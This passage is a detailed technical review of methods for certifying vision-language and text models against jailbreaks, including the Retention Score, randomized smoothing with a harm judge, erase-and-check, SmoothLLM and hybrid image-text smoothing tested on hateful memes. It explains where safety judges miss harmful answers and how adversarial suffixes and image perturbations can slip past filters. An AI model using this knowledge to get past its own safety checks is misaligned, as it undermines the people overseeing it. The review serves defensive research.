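| InstructBLIP | 0.164 | 84.5% |

The best evidence that the score can predict attacks is the rank correlation of −0.94 across the six systems. The only pair out of order, MiniGPT-4 and its base model, is nearly tied on both measures. If the six systems were unrelated, a match this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They are three pairs of related systems, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but it is still much stronger than evidence from three models alone.

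The agreement can be explained even if Retention-T captures nothing about the smallest successful perturbation. It measures whether a model complies with harmful requests when nobody is attacking it, and a model that complies with plain requests will presumably comply with disguised ones too.

Only the order of the Retention-T scores seems informative. LLaVA's base model resisted 99% of the attacks, yet scored about a third of the maximum of 1.2533. Its score should be close to the maximum if the judge gave nearly all its answers the lowest compliance rating and that rating meant a non-toxic score of 1. The judge may have rated many refusals as partly compliant, or the unpublished conversion from ratings to scores may be harsher than the obvious one.

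Li and colleagues conclude that adding vision can make a language model less safe. The data support this for two of the three models: ASR rose by 55.9 percentage points for InstructBLIP and 8.4 for LLaVA, but hardly changed for MiniGPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because MiniGPT-4's developers left the language model unchanged when they attached the vision part, whereas LLaVA's developers trained the two together.

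Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because InstructBLIP also kept its language model frozen and had by far the largest increase. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to a component that combines the text instruction with the image and passes the result to the language model. That is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways, and one example of each design isn't enough to separate these causes.

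### GPT-4V and Gemini

Li and colleagues also computed Retention-I for OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, using 20 prompts. Gemini let users choose how much harmful content to block, and the researchers tested all four settings.

| System | Average Retention-I |
|---|---|
| Gemini, blocking none | 0.247 |
| Gemini, blocking few | 1.193 |
| GPT-4V | 1.206 |
| Gemini, blocking some | 1.238 |
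| Gemini, blocking most | 1.245 |

In the paper's table, GPT-4V scores between Gemini's "few" and "some" settings. It is only 0.013 above "few", a gap that could be due to chance. The paper's text contradicts the table by placing GPT-4V between "some" and "most", while the abstract by Li and colleagues calls it similar to Gemini's medium settings.

The jump from "none" to "few" is mostly due to the scoring rule, under which each blocked request earns the full 1.2533. Suppose the filter only blocks some answers and leaves the rest as they were. The unblocked answers can't then add more to the average than all the answers did under "none", which was 0.247. The blocked requests must supply the rest, so their share is at least

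$$\frac{1.193 - 0.247}{1.2533} \approx 0.75.$$

On this assumption, Gemini blocked at least three quarters of the requests even at its second-lowest setting, so the score mainly measures how often the filter blocks requests. Blocking may still be the right response to provocative prompts, and an operator might well prefer it.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the filter withstands attack, because Li and colleagues report no ASR for any of the commercial systems. If an attacker found an image or prompt that got past the filter, the relevant score might be closer to the unfiltered model's 0.247. They also don't test whether the small differences between face groups, at most 0.004 for GPT-4V, predict attack success.

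### How much time the score saves

The table gives the full run times that Li and colleagues report, in minutes.

| Model | Retention-I | Image attack | Speedup | Retention-T | Text attack | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 43 | 507 | 12× | 1,482 | 2,928 | 2× |
| LLaVA | 33 | 1,005 | 31× | 1,449 | 2,925 | 2× |
| InstructBLIP | 106 | 493 | 5× | 1,511 | 2,961 | 2× |

The text score saves much less time. If its times cover all 1,000 paraphrases, each paraphrase took about 90 seconds, probably because the paraphrasing model and the 70-billion-parameter judge are slow. A smaller judge might speed up scoring considerably but could make more grading errors.

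The speedup is far greater for image classifiers. The GREAT Score's reported times range from 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack. The score is therefore roughly 450 to 1,800 times as fast, somewhat less than the 800 to 2,000 times that Li and colleagues state in the text.

A fairer baseline for the Retention Score is the share of toxic answers on the same generated inputs, which takes no longer to compute. Li and colleagues compare their score only with attacks, so their experiments don't show whether the margins predict attack success rate (ASR) any better than this share would.

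Other quick measures of classifier robustness are not presented as certificates. *RDI* (2025) proposes one based on how tightly a classifier groups images of the same class in its internal representation and how far apart it keeps different classes. The paper reports that this measure correlates more strongly with ASR than earlier metrics did and takes about one thirtieth of the time of a standard attack.

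### From vision-language models to text-only models

All five VLMs in these experiments date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about 2026 models. Li and colleagues have newer results for text-only language models from the GRE Score, which they first presented in 2024 and published in July 2026.

Li and colleagues found the Retention Score's ranking of eight models consistent with that of TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, and computed it 5 to 8 times faster than with traditional methods. Ranking eight models is a much more demanding test than ranking three, because a random ordering of eight would match a given one only once in 40,320 tries on average. But "consistent" may not mean identical, and a ranking averaged over five dimensions can agree well even if the score fails on one of them.

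Larger models did not always do better, and all eight models did worse on robustness and privacy than on the other dimensions.

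## 2025: Randomized smoothing with a harm judge

Randomized smoothing has the sound proof that the Retention Score lacks, but it counts votes for a fixed list of labels. A VLM writes sentences, so two refusals with slightly different wording are different outputs. If every possible answer were its own class, 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give $10^{500}$ classes, and the model's answers to two noisy copies of an image would rarely fall in the same one.

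Researchers first applied smoothing to vision-language models that don't write text. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) certified CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with short descriptions such as "a picture of a ship". CLIP turns the image and each description into vectors and picks the description whose vector is closest to the image's. Its output is a label, so Cohen's method applies directly.

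Certifying CLIP was slow because every new set of descriptions makes a new classifier that needs its own certificate. Nirala and colleagues stored the vectors of the noisy images and reused them for new descriptions, which made certification on ImageNet 46 times as fast. Drawing vectors from a fitted bell curve instead made it 137 times as fast, but the radii are then estimates and sometimes slightly exceed the certified ones. Storing image vectors would help much less with a VLM that writes text, because a new prompt requires a new answer for every noisy image.

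### From sentences to votes

Seferis and colleagues made the answers countable by having a judge label each one "harmful" or "harmless". Seferis had presented this split at an ICLR 2025 workshop, in *Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models*, and the full paper followed in September 2025 and appeared at the EMNLP conference that November. The procedure certifies one image with one prompt:

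1. Fix the prompt, and choose a noise level $\sigma$, a number of copies $n$ and an acceptable error probability $\alpha$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise.
3. Submit each copy to the VLM with the same prompt.
4. Pass each answer to the judge and count the harmless verdicts.
5. From the count, compute a lower bound $\underline{q}$ on the true share of harmless verdicts.
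6. If $\underline{q}$ is above one half, return the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{q})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 5 uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose the judge labels 950 of 1,000 answers harmless and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The method finds the true share of harmless answers at which a count of 950 or more would have a probability of 0.001. That share is about 0.925, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is 0.72.

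The same approach works whenever answers fall into a few categories. Seferis and colleagues also propose it for robots, whose models choose from a list of commands such as "gripper-open". *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies it to medical questions by extracting a short answer from the model's text and treating it as the class.

For open-ended text, Seferis and colleagues suggest grouping answers by meaning. A language model compares each new answer with those already seen. If it finds an equivalent, it adds a vote to that group. Otherwise, the answer starts a new group. The system then returns a representative answer from the largest group, which is more useful to a customer than the label "harmless".

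The statistics are less secure for this version. Cohen and colleagues choose the majority class with one set of noisy copies and estimate its share with another, but the algorithm for grouping answers uses the same copies for both. The groups can also depend on the order in which answers arrive, because answer A may resemble B and B may resemble C even though A and C differ. A careful tester would fix the groups first and then count votes on fresh copies. Harm moderation avoids the problem if the tester chooses "harmless" in advance as the class to certify.

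### When the judge makes mistakes

Cohen's theorem treats the VLM and the judge as one system, so the radius is valid for the judge's verdicts however inaccurate the judge is. Seferis and colleagues want a stronger result about answers that are actually harmless, not just judged harmless.

Let $p$ be the true share of harmless answers across noisy copies, $q$ the share that the judge labels harmless, and $e$ the judge's error rate. An answer gets a "harmless" label either because it is harmless and the judge is right, or because it is harmful and the judge is wrong:

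$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e).$$

Solving for $p$ gives their correction:

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

With an observed share of 0.80 and an error rate of 10%, the true share is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. The true share is higher because random errors move the observed share towards one half.

Their next theorem covers a judge with an unknown error rate $e$. The derivative of the corrected share with respect to $e$ is $(2q-1)/(1-2e)^2$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half. The corrected share is then lowest at $e = 0$, where it equals $q$. A tester can therefore ignore the judge's errors and still have a valid lower bound, as long as the error rate is below one half.

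This also makes it unsafe to use an upper limit on the judge's error rate in the correction. Suppose the observed share is 0.90 and the judge is known only to err at most 10% of the time. Using 10% gives an estimated true share of 1.00, but if the real error rate is 2%, the true share is only 0.917. Seferis and colleagues introduce $e$ as a bound on the error rate, but the formula is safe only with the exact rate or a lower limit.

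Both theorems assume that the judge misses harmful answers as often as it flags harmless ones. The proof replaces the probability of one particular mistake, labelling a harmful answer "harmless", with the probability of any mistake. Write $a$ for the share of harmful answers that the judge passes and $b$ for the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a, \qquad p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

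The table shows four judges that all report 80% harmless answers.

| Harmful answers passed ($a$) | Harmless answers flagged ($b$) | True harmless share | Radius for true harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.84 σ |
| 10% | 10% | 0.875 | 1.15 σ |
| 30% | 0% | 0.714 | 0.57 σ |
| 60% | 0% | 0.500 | 0 |

In this example, a judge that passes 30% of harmful answers and never flags harmless ones mislabels fewer than 9% of all answers. That error rate is far below one half, but the tester would still report a radius of $0.84\,\sigma$ when the true share supports only $0.57\,\sigma$. So the theorem fails without the assumption of equal errors.

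Ignoring the judge's errors is safe only if false alarms are at least as numerous as misses, that is, if $pb \ge (1-p)a$. This condition is easier to meet when the model is mostly harmless. If 90% of answers are harmless, the judge can miss harmful answers at up to nine times the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Ignoring the errors is riskiest with judges that rarely raise false alarms.

Some real judges do err in the dangerous direction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three general-purpose language models as judges. They caught between 6% and 65% of harmful answers, and 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. For every 100 harmful answers, these figures imply at least 35 misses and at most about 15 false alarms, so all three judges would overstate the harmless share on that test set.

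A classifier trained specifically to detect harm had the opposite fault. It caught 97.4% of harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so it raised roughly 19 false alarms for every 3 misses. A certificate based on its raw verdicts would be conservative on the same mix of answers. Seferis and colleagues used a general-purpose model, Gemma 2, as their judge. They expect such a judge to have "near-perfect accuracy", but they don't report its false-alarm and miss rates.

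The formula with separate error rates is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges, estimating the two error rates from human-labelled answers. The estimator requires a judge that is better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) expresses this as a true positive rate above the false positive rate, which in the notation here means $a+b<1$. When $a+b$ is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

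A certificate needs only a lower bound on $p$, which makes the problem easier. The formula gives its lowest value when $b$ is zero and $a$ is as large as possible. If $\bar{a}$ is an upper limit on the miss rate, then

$$p \ge \frac{\underline{q}-\bar{a}}{1-\bar{a}},$$

and Cohen's formula turns this share into a radius. The tester has to divide the error probability between the two estimates. With a miss rate of up to 30%, at least 65% of verdicts must be harmless before there is any certificate.

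The judge's miss rate is hard to estimate for a safe VLM because the model produces few harmful answers to calibrate on. If people find 20 harmful answers and the judge catches all of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Borrowing harmful answers from elsewhere is risky because judges become less reliable when the answers come from a different model or from jailbreak attacks, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that a change in writing style alone can raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. An increase that large would take a judge from a 6% miss rate to the 30% in the table.

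Seferis and colleagues also describe their radius as a "sound lower-bound of the robustness radius for the original VLM". This is wrong even with a perfect judge, because the theorem covers only the vote over noisy copies.

### How many noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 are enough and derive a scaling law for the resulting loss in radius.

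For a true share $p$, the lower bound from $n$ samples is on average about

$$p - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $z$ depends on the confidence level and is 3.29 for their $\alpha$ of 0.001. They put this lower bound into Cohen's formula, approximate $\Phi^{-1}$ with a simpler function, and divide by the radius that infinitely many samples would give. The remaining share of the radius is approximately

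$$1 - c(p)\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

They treat $c(p)$ as a constant, 1.64, for prompts whose harmless share is at least 0.7. The table compares the law with the largest radius that each sample size allows at $\sigma = 0.5$, which is reached only when every answer is harmless.

| Noisy copies | Share of the ideal radius under the law | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1.23 |
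| 10,000 | 95% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 1.91 |

Under the law, reducing the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the radius by about 16%. Reducing it to 100 shrinks the radius by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's "minimal loss".

The supposed constant also varies with the harmless share. By the formula in the paper's appendix, $c(p)$ is about 2.5 at a share of 0.7, 1.7 at 0.8, 1.3 at 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.99. In their earlier work on classifiers, Seferis and colleagues assumed shares of at least 0.8, where the constant fits fairly well. At a share of 0.7 and with 100 copies, a prompt keeps only about 17% of its ideal radius, compared with the 46% implied by the constant. This matters for safety testing because an attacker would choose prompts with low harmless shares.

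An inaccurate scaling law doesn't invalidate any certificate, because the Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the actual number of samples. The only effect is that testers misjudge how much radius they are giving up. The law also helps testers decide when to stop, since a few dozen answers can show that a prompt is unlikely to certify.

### Experiments on LLaVA and Llama

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 11 billion, and used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to judge the answers. They took the 40 openly harmful requests of Qi and colleagues, such as a request for instructions for robbing a bank, and the image from the same work. The main noise level was 0.5, and they also ran LLaVA at 0.25 and 1.0.

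LLaVA's average radius with 100 copies was roughly 60% of its radius with 1,000 copies and 50% of its radius with 10,000. The scaling law predicts 56% and 49%. But a model that never gave a harmful answer would produce almost the same ratios, 61% and 47%, because of how the Clopper–Pearson bound grows when all votes agree. Most of the harmless shares were close to 1, so this match with the predictions is weak evidence for the law at lower shares.

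Seferis and colleagues report the radii mostly as ratios. They describe the average radius with 10,000 copies as similar to that of image classifiers. At a noise level of 0.5, that average can't exceed the 1.60 in the table. Of the four prompts they show individually, one received no certificate because LLaVA mostly complied with it. Llama 3.2 had higher shares of harmless responses than LLaVA, which they attribute to Llama's stronger safety training.

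They also measured certified accuracy, here the share of prompts with a harmless majority and a radius of at least a given size. Averaged over the possible radii, certified accuracy was about 10% lower with 80 to 100 copies than with 1,000, and about 15% lower than with 10,000. Both drops were smaller than the theory's conservative estimates.

Noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a server can process many at once. On four A100 graphics processors, processing up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as generating a single answer. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 copies would take about an hour for one image and one prompt. A commercial service may not have this spare capacity, because providers already fill their processors with other users' requests.

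The paper's conclusion describes these results as "*provably* defending" against image jailbreaks. The experiments compute radii around an ordinary image, and the proof rules out attacks smaller than those radii. Seferis and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for the smoothed system, so they provide no evidence about larger attacks.

The judge in these experiments received only the VLM's answer, without the request or the image. This saves computation, but some answers are harmful only in context. "Yes, that dose is fine" could be good advice or dangerously wrong, depending on the question.

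### CeTAD and certified distances

A clear refusal and an answer that barely passes can both receive the same "harmless" verdict. In March 2025, Yin, Liu and colleagues proposed in *CeTAD* to certify a number instead, a "toxicity-aware distance" that measures how far apart a malicious answer and the intended answer are in meaning. They argue that it captures subtle differences often missed by cosine similarity, the standard comparison of two text vectors by their angle.

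Smoothing also works for regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), the smoothed output is the average over noisy inputs, and the certificate limits how far that average can move within a given radius. Suppose a distance runs from 0, for an answer with the same meaning as the malicious one, to 1. If the average is 0.80 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the shifted-probability bound of Cohen and colleagues guarantees an average of at least 0.63 after any image change of size 0.25.

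Other researchers use the median, as *FS-IQA* (2025) describes for models that rate image quality. The median doesn't require the output to have an upper or lower limit. With the same noise and the same change, the new median can't fall below the 31st percentile of the original distances. In either case, the operator still has to decide which distance is acceptable, and the guarantee is only as meaningful as the distance.

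CeTAD also adds Gaussian or Laplacian noise to the model's internal vectors. Laplacian noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and researchers generally use it for certificates in the L1 norm, which sums the absolute changes. Yin and colleagues aim to cover changes to individual pixels and to an image's structure, including when the defender can't see inside the model.

Adding noise to the internal vectors directly gives a certificate only against changes to those vectors. An attacker changes pixels, and the encoder may turn a tiny pixel change into a large change in the vectors. Converting the certified radius for the vectors into one for pixels requires a Lipschitz constant for the encoder, which smoothing was supposed to make unnecessary. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) avoids the conversion by smoothing the encoder itself. It guarantees a minimum cosine similarity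 between the image features before and after an L2-bounded attack, but similar features don't guarantee a harmless answer.

Yin and colleagues say in their abstract that the results "highlight the potential" of the approach, but the abstract gives no certified radius or attack success rate. *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models*, by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, provides better evidence that noise in internal vectors can help, although its defence has no certificate. The defence roughly halved the success rate of jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness. They found that the direction of the noise was critical for a good balance between safety and usefulness.

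### The price of a valid radius

Smoothing with a judge gives each prompt its own valid radius, which the Retention Score does not, but it requires more answers. Li and colleagues needed 2,500 answers to compute the Retention Score for 50 prompts and one group of faces. Certifying one image for the same 50 prompts, with 1,000 noisy copies per prompt, takes 50,000 answers, and the judge must evaluate each one. Using 100 copies per prompt reduces the total to 5,000 but makes the radii much smaller.

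The noise makes the answers worse. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.5 moves about a third of them by more than half the brightness range before clipping. A VLM may be unable to read a sign or recognise a face in such an image. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar addressed this in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* by adapting medical models to noisy inputs at the time of use, which significantly raised their certified accuracy.

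The poor image quality matters less for the requests in these experiments, because a model can refuse to help rob a bank without looking at the picture. When the harm depends on the picture, a "harmless" vote may mean only that the model couldn't make out the picture. Seferis and colleagues also paired the 40 requests with matching images from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of pictures of unethical or illegal activities, and found that the scaling law still held, but this test doesn't separate refusals from failures to see the image.

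The certificate still guarantees only the majority verdict for one fixed prompt. With $\alpha = 0.001$ for each of 40 prompts, the chance that at least one certificate is false is at most 4%, but none of them covers a reworded request. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to words and characters for future work, noting that text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise.

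## 2026: Certifying image and text changes together

Seferis and colleagues certify an image for one fixed prompt, but an attacker can usually edit the prompt as easily as the image. A certificate that covers both also needs a useful way to measure changes to text.

### Counting edits instead of measuring distance

Retention-T measures text changes as distance in BART's vector space, which doesn't correspond to any fixed number of changed words. A radius in that space would also cover only the prompts that BART's decoder generates from vectors within it. The decoder learned to produce ordinary sentences, so it might never produce a request followed by gibberish, as in many automated attacks. For word-level attacks, Li and colleagues themselves would prefer a certificate that counts edits.

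Certificates of that kind already existed for text-only systems. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which works with any filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full prompt or any shortened version. An attacker who appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request can't prevent the filter from checking the original request, because it is one of the shortened versions.

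The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, this was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. The Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts, even though each extra text it checks could trigger a false alarm.

The number of texts the filter must check rises steeply if the attacker can scatter the added tokens. For a 50-token prompt with up to three scattered tokens, it must check 20,876 texts. The guarantee also covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request.

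Other researchers adapted randomized smoothing to text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces random words and certifies the combined prediction against synonym substitutions. RanMASK, a later method, hides random words instead. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to text ranking, explains that hiding most words probably leaves few of the attacker's words visible.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give the bound for the case where each token is masked independently with probability $\beta$. All $d$ changed tokens disappear together with probability $\beta^d$, and the masked text then looks the same as it would have without the attack. An attack can therefore lower the share $p$ of votes for the original verdict by at most $1-\beta^d$:

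$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p - (1-\beta^d).$$

Certifying robustness to several changed words this way requires heavy masking. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that, when classifying news articles by topic, RanMASK's median certificate covered one changed word at a masking rate of 40% and five at 90%, while accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1%. A short request may lose its meaning when most of its words are masked, even though an article's topic remains recognizable.

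RanMASK's guarantee also covers only word replacements. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words instead, which extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions. It did better than RanMASK on four of five datasets. The paper found that another method, Text-CRS, could not guarantee robustness to even one edit in any text longer than two words.

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers. Its certificate assumes that an attack suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that the attack success rate declines gradually as more characters change. Their fitted curve for Llama 2 starts at about 30% and levels off at 1.3%.

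They propose a weaker assumption, that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the scrambled suffixes still work, and estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who finds a suffix that survives scrambling more often than $\varepsilon$ allows.

Chen and colleagues avoid assumptions about the attack and certify safety detectors that vote over randomly altered prompts. On AdvBench, a GPT-4o detector tolerated 2.02 replaced tokens on average. A Llama 3 detector tolerated 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix.

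### Hybrid randomized smoothing

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines image and text noise in one certificate. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and independently masks or replaces each eligible text token with probability $\beta$. A safety filter then labels each noisy image–text pair "safe" or "unsafe", and $p$ is the share of noisy copies of the original input labeled unsafe. An attacker tries to lower this share by changing up to $d$ tokens and moving the image by an L2 distance of up to $\epsilon$.

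As in Cohen's proof, the method looks for the worst filter consistent with $p$. For any noisy copy, with text $z_1$ and image $z_2$, the likelihood ratio compares how probable that copy is under the attacked input and under the original one. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the ratio is a product:

$$\gamma(z_1,z_2) = \gamma_1(z_1)\,\gamma_2(z_2).$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst filter flags copies as "unsafe" in order of increasing ratio, starting with those the attacked input rarely produces, until the flagged copies make up a share $p$ of the original input's copies. This minimizes the share of the attacked input's copies that it flags.

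With text alone, many copies have the same ratio. Under masking, for example, the ratio for every copy of the original text is either 0 or 1. A cutoff then includes a whole group or none of it, so the total probability of the flagged copies usually doesn't equal $p$. Chen and colleagues therefore let the worst filter flag a fraction of a group, as in the fractional knapsack problem, where one fills a bag of fixed capacity with items of different weight and value and can take part of an item.

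Gaussian image noise removes the ties. The image ratio $\gamma_2$ varies continuously, so two copies almost never have the same combined ratio, and a single cutoff $t$ can match any value of $p$ exactly. For an image change of size $r$, the cutoff solves

$$\sum_{z_1} p_1(z_1|x_1)\;\Phi\big(a(z_1)\big) = p, \qquad a(z_1) = \frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\,\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)}.$$

Here $p_1(z_1|x_1)$ is the probability that the original text $x_1$ turns into $z_1$, and $\Phi(a(z_1))$ is the share of noisy images that keep the combined ratio below $t$. The left side rises steadily with $t$, so a computer can find the solution by repeated halving. The guaranteed unsafe share after the attack is

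$$V = \sum_{z_1} p_1(z_1|x_1')\;\Phi\!\left(a(z_1) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $x_1'$ is the attacked text. Delattre and colleagues prove that $V$ never rises as the image change grows, so only the largest allowed change, $r=\epsilon$, needs checking. With standard masking or replacement noise, all attacks on the same number of tokens give the same value, so nobody has to search through possible texts.

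The two older certificates are special cases. If the text doesn't change, $\gamma_1$ is always 1, the first equation gives $\Phi(a)=p$, and the second becomes Cohen's bound $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$. If the image change becomes negligible compared with the noise, the result approaches the knapsack bound for text alone.

### A worked case

For masking, the sums reduce to one line. In a share $1-\beta^d$ of the original copies, at least one of the tokens the attacker will change is still visible. The attacked input can't produce these copies, so the worst filter flags them first. In the remaining copies the changed tokens are all masked and only the image differs. If $p$ exceeds $1-\beta^d$, this gives

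$$V = \beta^d\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p-(1-\beta^d)}{\beta^d}\right) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

(Strictly, the formal theorem excludes masking, because it assumes that the original text could also produce every noisy text the attacked one can. The bound still holds, since the worst filter simply calls the additional texts safe.)

Suppose a filter flags 95% of noisy copies, with $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, and rejects an input if at least half of its copies are unsafe.

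| Changed tokens | Guaranteed unsafe share, image unchanged | Certified image radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.822 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.621 |
| 3 | 0.679 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.606 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.176 |
| 6 | 0.481 | none |

When certified separately, the filter has an image radius of 0.822 and a text budget of five tokens, but these limits may not hold if an attacker changes both the image and the text. For example, moving the image by 0.75 leaves a guaranteed unsafe share of 0.558, and changing two tokens leaves 0.760, both high enough to certify. Making both changes leaves only 0.418, which is too low. The image certificate assumes the original text, so its starting value of 0.95 no longer applies once the attacker changes the text.

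Delattre and colleagues conclude that separate certificates don't compose. This is true for the full budgets, but one can still apply the two bounds in sequence if both kinds of noise are present throughout. With two changed tokens, applying the image bound first and then the text bound gives a valid radius of 0.574. The joint formula gives 0.621, which is only about 8% larger. The gain depends heavily on the settings, and the joint formula can double the radius with those used in the experiment below.

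### The experiment with hateful memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained to classify content under a written safety policy. They wanted inputs whose harm comes from the combination of image and text, so they started with Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned pictures. They discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe on their own, used an image editor to remove the writing from the pictures, and checked that the pictures alone were safe. They kept 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe when given both the picture and the caption. One caption reads "Look how many people love you", which is harmless without its picture.

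In the main test, the attacker could append a suffix of limited length and change the image within an L2 radius. The defence gave each suffix token a 0.25 probability of being replaced with a random one, added Gaussian noise to the image, and then ran it through a denoiser. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and had a 1% risk of error. For suffixes of up to three tokens and image changes of up to 0.5, the certified accuracy (the share of examples with a proved verdict) was 38% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 36% at $\sigma=1$. For suffixes of five or more tokens, almost no examples could be certified, even with hardly any change to the image.

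| Method | Average image radius | Average text budget (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

These averages look better than the certified accuracy because they cover only 100 examples, selected for being certifiable by at least one method. If none of the other 300 examples were certifiable, the averages over all 400 would be about a quarter as large. The image radius of 3.76 allows for only one added token, so the last row doesn't describe a single joint budget, although the conference slides by Delattre and colleagues can be read that way.

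When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the caption, the average text budget fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Changing "love" to "hate" in the caption above can alter the verdict, so the true minimum for some memes is one word. Noise that replaced a quarter of all tokens at random also cut the filter's accuracy from 100% to 32%, whereas noise confined to the suffix left it at 95%.

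Confining the noise to the suffix requires knowing where the original text ends, but in ordinary use the filter receives one continuous prompt. If the boundary were known, the filter could simply delete the suffix. The suffix certificate is therefore most relevant to systems with a fixed layout that marks the untrusted text.

An older multimodal method, MMCert, keeps random subsets of words and image patches instead of adding noise. It certified none of about 100 memes. Even when it kept half of each input, the filter flagged only 12% of the copies as unsafe on average, because a meme's hateful meaning often depends on a few details all being present.

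Hybrid certification took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for certifying the image alone. Delattre and colleagues also ran the method on 1,680 samples from MM-SafetyBench, of which 7.5% were harmful only when the image and text were combined. For that group, the average budgets were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

### A very low threshold

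All these results depend on an unusual rule, under which the smoothed filter rejects an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) are unsafe. With a majority vote, the same noise could not certify even one changed token. When tokens are masked at a rate of 0.25 and $d$ tokens have changed, the guaranteed unsafe share is at most $0.25^d$, which is 25% for one token, 6% for two and 1.6% for three. Random replacement gives nearly the same limits when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the tester uses 10,000 copies.

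Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative. It is cautious in that the filter rejects an input on very little evidence, but it also makes certificates easier to obtain and harmless inputs more likely to be rejected. A harmless meme passes only if practically none of its noisy copies triggers a false alarm. The paper reports the smoothed filter's accuracy but no separate false-alarm rate for harmless inputs at this threshold.

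An operator also needs enough copies to notice such rare verdicts. If the unsafe share equals the threshold, 10,000 copies have a 37% chance of including an unsafe one. Raising that chance to 99% requires 100,000 copies, which would take about 26 minutes per input at the speed reported for image noise.

Delattre and colleagues attacked the smoothed filter directly, alternately adjusting the suffix and the image. Within the certified budgets, the attack reached a "Safe%" of about 74%. The paper defines this figure as the share of trials that cross the threshold, which would contradict the certificate, but then interprets it as the probability of a "safe" verdict. The second reading fits the paper's conclusion. If it is right, the attack never broke the certificate, but it would have defeated a majority vote in a typical case.

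### A verdict on the input, not the answer

The Retention Score concerns a VLM's output, whereas this experiment certifies a filter's classification of the input. It proves that small changes to an input the filter already flags can't make the filter accept it. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that the filter wrongly accepts or harmless questions that happen to draw toxic answers.

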